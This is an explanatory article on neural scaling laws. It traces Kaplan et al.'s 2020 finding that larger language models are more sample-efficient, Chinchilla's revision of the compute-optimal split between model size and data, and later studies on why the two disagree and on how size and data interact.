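# The sample efficiency of larger language models (Kaplan et al., 2020) and its revision

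## What Kaplan et al. measured and what they advised

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, reported that larger language models are more sample-efficient than smaller ones. A larger model learns to predict text as well as a smaller one after training on less text and for fewer steps. Based on this and related measurements, the paper advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to make the model bigger, and to stop training it well before it stopped improving.

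### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers its behavior depends on, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has, N. Kaplan and colleagues left out of N the embedding parameters, which form the tables that turn each token and its position in the text into numbers. Without them, models of different depths followed a single trend.

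At each optimization step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's errors on that batch, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. A run of S steps with B tokens per batch processes D = B × S tokens. D includes repeated text every time it is processed, while the number of unique tokens counts it only once. One pass through the unique tokens is an epoch.

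The loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in a test text, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens and expressed in nats. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the correct token. The loss cannot reach zero because text is not perfectly predictable. It falls more and more slowly during training, and a model has converged when further steps hardly lower it.

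Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026), each token takes about two operations per parameter for the prediction and four more to calculate the adjustments, so C is roughly 6 × N × D. With fixed compute, doubling the model's size therefore halves the number of tokens it can be trained on.

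### The training runs

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The smallest had 768 non-embedding parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion. They used text from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma points. It holds about 23 billion tokens, of which they set aside 0.66 billion for testing.

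Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, each using a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose for the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. A standard run thus processed 131 billion tokens and went through WebText2 about six times. Despite this repetition, Kaplan et al. saw no overfitting, except perhaps in the largest models. Overfitting occurs when a model fits the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of its loss on new text. They therefore treated the full WebText2 as a stand-in for unlimited data.

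Kaplan et al. also tested whether a model's shape affected its loss when its size, N, was held fixed. The loss varied by only a few percent across a wide range of shapes. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 narrower layers.

The most direct evidence that larger models are more sample-efficient is a plot of loss against tokens processed, for models from a thousand to a billion parameters. Larger models reach any given loss after fewer tokens. Another plot shows how many training steps and tokens each model needed to reach several fixed values of the loss. The smallest model able to reach a given loss needed almost 100 times as many tokens as a very large one. The difference is so large partly because a model that can only just reach a given loss approaches it very slowly.

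Those plots count tokens processed, including repeats. To test the effect of unique tokens, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on subsets of WebText2 as small as 22 million tokens, stopping each run when the test loss stopped falling. Larger models again reached a lower loss on the same text, but on small subsets the gains from size stopped as the models began to overfit.

### Steps, tokens and the critical batch size

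Nearly all the runs used the same batch size, which complicates the comparison. The number of steps a model needs depends on how much text is in each batch, so a model that needs fewer steps does not necessarily need less data if the models would do best with different batch sizes. Kaplan and colleagues used an earlier theory from the same group to account for this.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, started from the gradient, the list of numbers that gives the best direction in which to adjust the parameters. A batch yields only an estimate of it. When the batch is small the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps, at almost no cost in extra data. When the batch is very large the estimate is already close to exact, and doubling the batch doubles the data for almost no saving in steps. The formula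 they proposed for this trade-off, for any fixed target loss, is

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

where S is the number of steps and E the number of tokens (or other examples) processed, Smin is the fewest steps that could reach the target with enormous batches, and Emin the fewest tokens that could reach it with tiny ones. The ratio Emin/Smin is the critical batch size. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens, a reasonable compromise between time and cost.

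There is a simple reason to expect the size of the model to matter little here. The turning point should lie near the gradient noise scale, which is the total variance of the gradient's components divided by the gradient's squared length. Both quantities are sums over all the parameters, so the number of parameters roughly cancels. The gradient does shrink as the loss falls, while the noise stays about the same, and the critical batch size should therefore grow as a model improves. McCandlish and colleagues found this pattern in LSTMs, an older kind of language network. Kaplan and colleagues then measured the critical batch size in Transformers of two sizes and found that it followed the loss in the same way in both:

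Bcrit = 2×10^8 / L^4.8 tokens

The critical batch size doubles with every 13 percent fall in the loss, and is about 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3.0. Two models at the same loss have the same critical batch size, even if they have different numbers of parameters. The minimum number of tokens needed to reach a given loss (Emin) is the critical batch size (Bcrit) times the minimum number of steps (Smin). So if one model's minimum number of steps to reach that loss is a fifth of another's, its minimum number of tokens is also a fifth.

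That conversion rests on only two model sizes, but later measurements mostly support it. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly the same noise scale at equal loss for language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters. The noise scale underestimated the critical batch size for language, but this does not affect the 2020 results, because Kaplan and colleagues relied on direct measurements of the critical batch size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) ties the critical batch size to the amount of training data instead of the loss. With the data held fixed, a model eight times as large had a critical batch size only about 20 percent greater. If they are right, a larger model that reaches a given loss on less data would have a somewhat smaller critical batch size at that point, and would save more in tokens than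 in steps.

### The learning-curve law

With step counts adjusted for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues could describe the training curves of all their models with one formula:

L(N, S) = (Nc/N)^0.077 + (Sc/S)^0.76

Here S is the minimum number of steps just defined, Nc is 6.5×10^13 and Sc is 2,100. The size term, which contains N, is the loss that a model of that size would approach if training went on forever. The training term, which contains S, is the excess loss that remains after S steps.

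The training term does not include N, so under the law a large model approaches its own final loss no faster than a small one does. It reaches any given loss in fewer steps because its final loss is lower.

For models with 100 million and 1 billion parameters, the law predicts final losses of 2.80 and 2.35, respectively. The table shows the tokens and compute each model needs to reach losses of 3.0 and 2.85. The token counts come from the critical batch size, and the compute from 6 × N × D.

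| Target loss | Parameters | Minimum steps | Minimum tokens | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 100 million | 17,800 | 19 billion | 1.1×10^19 |
| 3.0 | 1 billion | 3,700 | 3.9 billion | 2.4×10^19 |
| 2.85 | 100 million | 117,000 | 160 billion | 9.6×10^19 |
| 2.85 | 1 billion | 5,200 | 7.1 billion | 4.3×10^19 |

At a loss of 3.0, the larger model needs 4.8 times less data than the smaller one, but each token takes ten times as much compute to process, so the run uses about twice the compute. At 2.85, the smaller model is close to its limit and needs a lot of data to reduce its loss by the last few hundredths of a nat. The larger model now needs about 22 times less data and uses less than half the compute. The two use the same amount of compute at a loss of about 2.90. The smaller model cannot get below 2.80, however much data it is trained on.

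The example separates two properties that are easy to run together. Sample efficiency concerns how few tokens a model needs to reach a given loss, and under this law it always improves with size. Compute efficiency concerns how little compute the model needs, and for each target loss there is a size at which it is best. A model with 10 billion parameters would need only about half as much data as the 1-billion model to reach 3.0, at more than five times the compute. (That estimate falls in the first few thousand steps, where Kaplan and colleagues warned that the fit is poor.)

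Step counts are also less certain when the target loss is close to the lowest a model can reach. Kaplan et al. estimated that the final loss varies by about 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random starting point. If the small model's final loss shifted by that much, its 117,000 steps could become anything from about 73,000 to 241,000. It would still need more steps than the larger model, but the factor of 22 is imprecise.

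### From the law to the advice

The law can also answer a planning question: given a fixed amount of compute, how large should the model be? Since C = 6 × N × B × S, the budget pays for S = C/(6NB) steps. Putting this into the law gives

L = (Nc/N)^0.077 + (6 × N × B × Sc / C)^0.76

For a fixed compute budget, a larger N shrinks the size term but increases the training term, because a bigger model gets fewer training steps. If N rises by 1 percent, the size term falls by 0.077 percent and the training term rises by 0.76 percent. The loss is lowest where these changes cancel, which happens when the training term is 0.077/0.76, or about a tenth, of the size term. (B also depends on the loss, but at the minimum a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, so this dependence drops out.) Since the size term is the loss the model would reach at convergence, the best use of a compute budget, by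 this calculation, is to train a model big enough that the compute runs out while the loss is still about 10 percent above that value.

This advice went against common practice. Kaplan and colleagues took 2 percent above the converged loss as a typical stopping point and compared training to that point with compute-efficient training to the same loss. The compute-efficient run uses a model 2.7 times as large, makes 7.7 times fewer updates, and needs 65 percent less compute.

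The same balance determines how model size, batch size and the number of training steps should grow with the compute budget. To lower the loss by 1 percent, N must rise by about 13 percent (1/0.077), the batch by 4.8 percent (1/0.21, from the unrounded exponent of the critical batch size) and the steps by 1.3 percent (1/0.76). Compute is the product of the three, so most of its growth goes into the model. Kaplan and colleagues predicted that N would grow as C^0.71. When they measured the best model size for each budget directly from their runs, they got C^0.73, an exponent that later studies revised. Data grew as C^0.27, and nearly all of that growth went into larger batches. The number of steps grew as C^0.03, which they could not distinguish from no growth.

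Kaplan et al. advised using ten times the compute to train a model about five times larger on about twice as much data. With a billion times the compute, the model would be almost four million times larger and the dataset about 270 times larger, but the number of training steps would less than double.

This advice depends on larger models being more sample-efficient, because a larger model that needed just as many tokens would take more compute to train. But greater sample efficiency isn't enough to justify choosing the larger model. At a loss of 3.0, the billion-parameter model in the table needs fewer tokens than the other model but more compute. How far to increase model size depends on the fitted exponents, and different exponents would give different advice even if larger models were still more sample-efficient.

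Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that they had no theory to explain the laws and little confidence in the critical batch size outside the range of losses they had measured. They also acknowledged that they had not tried higher learning rates for runs that end well short of convergence, which were the runs they recommended. But the model size does not need to be exact, since by their formula a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

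### A contradiction between the laws

Kaplan et al. noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. Besides the learning-curve law, they had fitted a law for limited data, which gives the best loss a large model can reach with D unique tokens, however long it trains. That loss falls as D^−0.095. In compute-efficient training, the data grow only as about C^0.26, even if no text repeats, so the best loss the data allow falls as roughly C^−0.03. But the law for compute-efficient training has the loss falling faster, as C^−0.05. The two curves must eventually cross, and beyond that point the law for compute-efficient training predicts a lower loss than the law for limited data allows.

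Kaplan and colleagues placed the crossing near 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (about 10^24 operations). Small changes in the exponents move these numbers by a factor of ten in either direction. They wrote that the obvious interpretation was that the laws break down at or before that point. They also suggested a bolder interpretation, that models at that point would have learned everything that can be reliably learned from text, which would make 1.7 nats per token a rough estimate of how inherently unpredictable language is.

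Nine months later, much of the same team offered a plainer explanation in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). They found that larger models also needed fewer steps to reach a given loss on images, video and mathematics problems, and that the best model size again grew as about C^0.7. They then plotted the training curves of image models of increasing size against the data-limit law. The bigger the model, the closer its curve came to the limit during a single pass through the data. In a forum post, *the scaling inconsistency*, the blogger nostalgebraist compared this to mining a quarry. A bigger model is a better extractor, and upgrading it helps as long as it leaves most of the material behind. Once it takes out nearly everything on the first pass, only a bigger quarry, meaning more data, will help.

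If that is what happens, the rule of stopping 10 percent above the converged loss must fail for large enough models, because they will be less than 10 percent above their converged loss by the end of the first epoch. Henighan and colleagues had not tested the hypothesis, but they noted that the best split between model size and data might eventually change if it was true.

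## How Chinchilla changed the advice, and why the two studies disagreed

For about two years, developers did much as Kaplan and colleagues had advised, building larger models but training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. The last column of the table gives tokens per parameter, the usual measure of how long a model trained relative to its size.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
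|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues compiled these figures in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that such models were far too large for the compute used to train them. They estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

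### Three estimates of the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to find the compute-optimal split between model size and tokens, meaning the one with the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Like Kaplan et al., they assumed that the best model size N grows as C^a, where C is training compute. They estimated the allocation exponent a, which was 0.73 in the 2020 advice, in three ways.

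One method was to compare training curves. They trained each model size four times, with run lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. This gave an exponent of 0.50.

Another method was to fix the compute. For each of nine budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 operations, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens so that the total compute stayed the same. Plotted against model size, the final losses for each budget form a valley, because the smallest models are too small and the largest have seen too little text. They fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best size, and got an exponent of 0.49.

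They also fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from limited training data. The learning-curve law of 2020 had no E, so it implied that a large enough model could reach zero loss.

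As with the 2020 law, the loss for a fixed compute budget is lowest when a small change in N raises one term by as much as it lowers the other. This happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. To keep the two equal as compute grows, N must grow as C^(β/(α+β)). The exponent would be exactly one half if α and β were equal, but the fit gave 0.46.

By all three estimates, parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. With ten times the compute, Hoffmann et al. would make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times more tokens. By their account, the 2020 advice was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times more tokens. When they repeated the fixed-compute experiment on two other datasets, the exponent for model size was 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code.

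### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three estimates put the best model size for the compute DeepMind had spent on Gopher between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 percent and was worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 percent. It also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text, though Hoffmann et al. gave this less weight because a larger training set is more likely to contain some of the test passages.

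The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into adjustments) and a slightly different tokenizer. In a test with a 680-million-parameter model, Chinchilla's optimizer settings alone lowered the loss. In a smaller, better-controlled experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10^21 operations each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the best size under the 2020 law, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. Both had the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

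The formula shows where the gain comes from. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected its constants, giving

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, Gopher's limited size adds 0.050 nats and its limited data adds 0.132, bringing the total loss to 2.00. For Chinchilla, the corresponding figures are 0.081 and 0.075, bringing the total to 1.97. Making the model four times smaller raises the loss by 0.031 nats, while training on more text lowers it by 0.057.

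Hoffmann and colleagues agreed with the earlier advice that a compute-optimal run should stop before the model reaches its lowest possible loss. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss would approach 1.90 if training went on forever, and its training stopped about 4 percent above that. The 2020 rule was to stop about 10 percent above the converged loss at every scale. In the newer formula, the percentage shrinks as models grow, because E is constant while the other two terms fall. This fits the suspicion of Henighan and colleagues that the 10 percent rule would fail for large models.

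*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 split, assuming Chinchilla's law is correct. The two splits are about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan et al. tested. Above that range, Chinchilla's split is increasingly more efficient, by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels. This estimate is an extrapolation, and for many models it is unclear which rule the developers followed.

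### Why the exponents differed

Hoffmann et al. attributed the disagreement to the learning rate schedule. In Kaplan et al.'s standard runs, the learning rate fell to zero over 131 billion tokens, so after 10 billion tokens it was still near its peak. A run planned to end at 10 billion tokens would have lowered the rate and reached a better loss. Measuring the loss partway through a longer run therefore makes short runs look worse than they need to be. Hoffmann et al. showed that a schedule more than 25 percent too long noticeably harms the final loss, but not that it changes the best split between model size and data.

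Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested that in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They copied Kaplan et al.'s batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters, then corrected the suspected causes one after another. Their analysis covers more than 900 training runs and 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters. They used two web-text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2, the second of which resembles the data Kaplan et al. used.

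| Setup | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan et al.'s settings | 0.84 | 0.86 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.71 | 0.70 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 | 14 to 16 |

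The biggest drop came from counting the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left its parameters out of N, and so left its work out of their compute estimates. This hardly matters in a large model. The layer holds about 8 percent of the parameters Porian et al. counted in their largest model, but 94 percent in their smallest, which shrinks from 5.2 million parameters to 0.33 million without it. The largest model is really about 170 times the size of the smallest, but leaving out the layer makes it look 2,500 times the size. The range of compute estimates stretches by the same factor, which moves an exponent below 1 up toward 1.

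The next correction was to the warmup, the opening steps in which the learning rate rises. Kaplan et al. used 3,000 warmup steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, which is longer than the whole ideal training run for some small models. At low compute budgets, the best available choice was therefore an even smaller model, trained for longer than ideal to get past the warmup. Beyond that point, the ideal number of tokens grew slowly with compute, so model size appeared to grow fast. When Porian and colleagues set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, the exponent fell to 0.60.

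Matching the learning rate decay to the length of each run, as Hoffmann et al.'s explanation called for, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Porian and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by tuning the optimizer. With Kaplan et al.'s batch of 524,288 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues instead chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size and adjusted β2, which controls how long the optimizer averages over past gradients. These runs gave an exponent of 0.50 even though the learning rate stayed constant after warmup. Decay lowers the loss, especially in larger runs, but Chinchilla's exponent does not depend on it.

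Porian and colleagues tuned these settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased their result toward Chinchilla's. They checked for this and judged the effect small, and the exponent had already fallen to 0.57 before the tuning.

Kaplan et al. are known for 0.73, but a direct fit to their fixed-batch runs gave 0.88, which is closer to the starting value of 0.84. They knew that the batch was too large for efficient training at high losses, so they used the critical-batch-size formula to estimate the compute each result would have needed with very small batches. This adjusted fit gave 0.73, and they based their advice on it. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted figure, getting 0.72 when they kept their tuned optimizer settings but put back the long warmup and the uncounted last layer. By this account, Kaplan and colleagues had largely dealt with the batch-size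 problem, but the other two errors remained.

### A second explanation from the formula alone

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by calculation. They started with Chinchilla's formula and asked what Kaplan et al. would have measured if it were true.

To do that, they needed to convert total parameters into non-embedding ones. If models keep the same proportions as they grow, the embedding parameters increase with the width of the network and the rest with the cube of the width. So

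total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the non-embedding count and the constant comes from the models Hoffmann et al. trained. At about 10 million non-embedding parameters, the embeddings make up half the model.

Pearce and Song then used the formula to simulate training curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings, which was Kaplan et al.'s range. They fitted a power law relating the best non-embedding size to non-embedding compute, and its exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann et al.'s original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. The relationship is not a true power law, and the exponent falls back to Chinchilla's value for much larger models, where the embeddings become negligible.

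They also trained five models with at most 5 million parameters each. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were left out. Changing the decay schedule moved the exponent only between 0.46 and 0.49. Using one learning rate for every size, instead of the best one for each, raised it to 0.58.

Both teams therefore trace the largest part of the disagreement to uncounted parameters in small models, and both find that decay matters little. They differ over warmup. Pearce and Song get an exponent close to 0.73 without it, while Porian and colleagues need both the long warmup and the uncounted layer, so it is still unsettled how much of the gap is due to warmup. Porian et al.'s account is more complete because it reproduces both of the 2020 exponents at roughly the original compute scale, about a thousand times that of Pearce and Song's experiments.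 Pearce and Song's calculation, however, shows that counting parameters this way would have produced an exponent near 0.73 even if Chinchilla's formula were exactly right and every run perfectly tuned.

### How firm the revision is

Of Hoffmann et al.'s three estimates, the one from the formula stood out. It gave an exponent of 0.46 with an 80 percent interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which is far too narrow for about 400 runs. It also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla was trained on 20.

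Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colors of the points in a published chart. They excluded five more runs that had very little data for their model size, because the formula fits them badly. Their new fit gave an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues then confirmed that they had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published formula had made its predictions even worse. The corrected formula agreed with the other two methods, which strengthened the new advice.

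The formula is less reliable for predicting how low the loss will go. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four sets of published runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. For each set, they found other constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure but gave different forecasts at 300 times the largest compute tested. The predicted compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. These forecasts fix the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, so they do not test how to split a compute budget.

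Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in Hoffmann et al.'s paper differ by up to 15 percent from those implied by the model designs listed beside them. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying them all by a constant changes the ratio but keeps it the same across compute budgets, while adding or subtracting a constant makes the ratio rise or fall with compute. Leaving out embeddings is roughly like subtracting a constant, since it removes a larger share of a small model's parameters.

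These checks all reuse the same runs, but other developers have found similar results with their own. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2023 replication by Anil et al. and work by DeepSeek. DeepSeek also found that size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, with fewer tokens per parameter when the text is of higher quality. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than they predicted, because the best size seemed to grow more slowly near the largest budgets they tested.

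The most recent criticism concerns the fixed-compute method, which many laboratories have adopted. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that it gives slightly wrong answers even on noise-free data. The method fits a symmetrical parabola to the losses, but the true loss curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the parabola's lowest point misses the true minimum. With exponents like Chinchilla's and model sizes from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best one, the error is about 4 percent. It is the same at every budget, so it doesn't change the allocation exponent. The error can be larger in real experiments, because the sizes tested are often not centered on the best one.

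For Llama 3, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, Czech and colleagues found that the method overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60 percent compared with fitting the formula directly. They estimated that this wastes only 6.5 percent of the training compute, or about $1.4 million, because the loss changes little near the best token count. On the Chinchilla data, the same comparison at Chinchilla's compute budget gave a waste of 37.9 percent, which fell to 12.5 percent after they filtered out problematic data.

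## Whether larger models still need less data, and why

The Chinchilla study overturned the 2020 advice on model size, but its formula still implies that larger models need less data to reach a given loss. The table uses the formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants and a target loss of 2.3.

| Parameters | Loss after unlimited training | Tokens to reach 2.3 | Compute (operations) |
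|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.61 | never reaches it | – |
| 1 billion | 2.17 | 340 billion | 2.1×10^21 |
| 10 billion | 1.98 | 26 billion | 1.6×10^21 |
| 70 billion | 1.90 | 14 billion | 6.0×10^21 |

Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters cuts the data needed to reach a loss of 2.3 by a factor of 13 and the compute by about a quarter. Going from 10 billion to 70 billion cuts the data by less than half and takes nearly four times the compute. Every model needs at least about 8.7 billion tokens, because with fewer, the data term alone keeps the loss above 2.3. Models with fewer than about 420 million parameters can't reach that loss with any amount of data.

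The figure for 70 billion parameters is the least reliable because it means training on only 0.2 tokens per parameter. The runs that Besiroglu et al. left out of their fit had fewer than 0.4, and some of the larger models trained on so little data had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models with similar compute. If that is typical, a 70-billion-parameter model would need more than 14 billion tokens, and the benefit of extra size would diminish even faster.

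### Two meanings of sample efficiency

The claim that larger models are more sample-efficient can mean that a larger model reaches a given loss with fewer tokens, as in the table, or that each additional token lowers a larger model's loss by more.

Chinchilla's formula implies that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, but it rules out their gaining more from extra data. The formula adds separate terms for size and data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. Going from 20 billion to 40 billion tokens lowers it by 0.080 nats, whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 70 billion. The larger model needs fewer tokens only because its size term is smaller, as in the 2020 learning-curve law, which is also additive.

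If each token does help a larger model more, size and data reinforce each other. An additive formula would then be inaccurate for models with an unusual balance of the two, such as small models trained for a very long time.

### Testing whether size and data interact

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) tested for such an interaction without first assuming a particular scaling law. It used the mixed derivative of the loss, ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the effect of extra data changes as the model grows. This derivative is zero in any additive formula. If it is negative, extra data lowers the loss more for larger models.

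They used Farseer, a public collection of 404 runs that trained models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters on 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. Around each run, they fitted a small polynomial surface to the losses of neighboring runs and read the mixed derivative off its coefficients. It was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative. But the effect is small enough to miss. The benefit of an extra token grew with model size N roughly as N^0.07, so a model ten times larger gained only about 17 percent more from it.

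Videau and colleagues then proposed a formula that allows for the interaction:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. With k between 0 and 1, a given reduction in the data term lowers the loss more when the sum in brackets is already small, as it is for a large model. Kaplan et al. used a similar coupled formula in 2020 for training on limited data, but with less freedom in the exponents. The fitted k was 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on a second grid of models with up to 4.9 billion parameters, which Videau et al. trained themselves. On the second grid, the evidence for the interaction comes from this fit, not from a direct estimate of the derivative.

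To compare the two formulas, they fitted both to part of each grid and predicted the losses of the remaining runs. The table gives the average error in percent.

| Runs predicted | Farseer, additive | Farseer, coupled | Second grid, additive | Second grid, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond the grid in both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

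The coupled formula does better everywhere, though only slightly on the most distant Farseer runs. Part of the additive formula's error there seems to come from E, which is hard to estimate. When Videau and colleagues used a fitting method that leaves E out until the end, the additive formula's error on those runs fell to 0.79 percent, compared with 1.55 percent for the coupled one.

The interaction is also weaker in the Chinchilla data, where k was 0.77 and the coupled formula was about as accurate as the original. Videau and colleagues suggest that training settings partly explain why the interaction's strength differs between grids, since poorly tuned runs could hide it.

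*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with careful tuning, did find a strong one. The researchers trained models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. For each combination of size and data, they tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. They then fitted both formulas to the smaller models and predicted the losses of the largest. The typical error was 0.0174 nats for the additive formula and 0.0056 for the coupled one, with k again about 0.41. According to their fitted constants, going from 20 billion to 40 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.047 nats for a 100-million-parameter model and by 0.070 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

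The same pattern appears when models are trained many times on the same small dataset. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 100 million unique tokens with training on 400 million. The gap in loss widened as the models grew from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

Larger models therefore seem more sample-efficient in both senses, at least in well-tuned runs with up to a few billion parameters. The gain in the second sense is smaller and depends more on the data and training settings.

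### Why size helps with rare patterns

One explanation starts from the fact that some patterns in text are far more common than others. Xu and colleagues describe a derivation by Eric Michaud that treats a language model as a collection of separate skills whose frequencies of use follow a power law. The loss depends on how many skills the model has learned, and either its size or its data can limit that number. When size is the limit, the model learns few new skills from more data, so the derivation leads naturally to a coupled formula.

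Measurements of individual tokens fit this account. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the loss on each token of a test text across more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A token's loss typically stayed flat, fell over a short interval and then leveled off. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later. The smooth curve of the average loss is mostly the sum of these small steps. Wang et al. found the same pattern whether they increased training steps, data or model size.

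A small model can't always learn a rare pattern by training longer to get more examples of it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that this is because updates from common tasks overwrite what the model has learned from rare ones.

Huang and colleagues first studied a simple network trained on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some much more frequent than others. Even the smaller networks could learn any one task, but all the tasks had to share one layer of limited width. They proved that the best network of width N keeps the N most useful features, where a feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much it contributes to that task. A narrow network therefore represents minor details of common tasks before the main features of rare ones. In their experiments, narrow networks did poorly on rare tasks after 100,000 steps, and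 training up to ten times longer did not lower the loss further.

Wide networks did learn the rare tasks, including one that made up only 0.25 percent of the examples. Updates from common tasks shrink as the network learns those tasks. Once a wide network has learned them, the updates fade and stop disturbing the features for the rare tasks.

Huang and colleagues checked this by withholding a rare task for many steps and then presenting all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot almost all of it before the next, while wide networks retained more of it and built on it.

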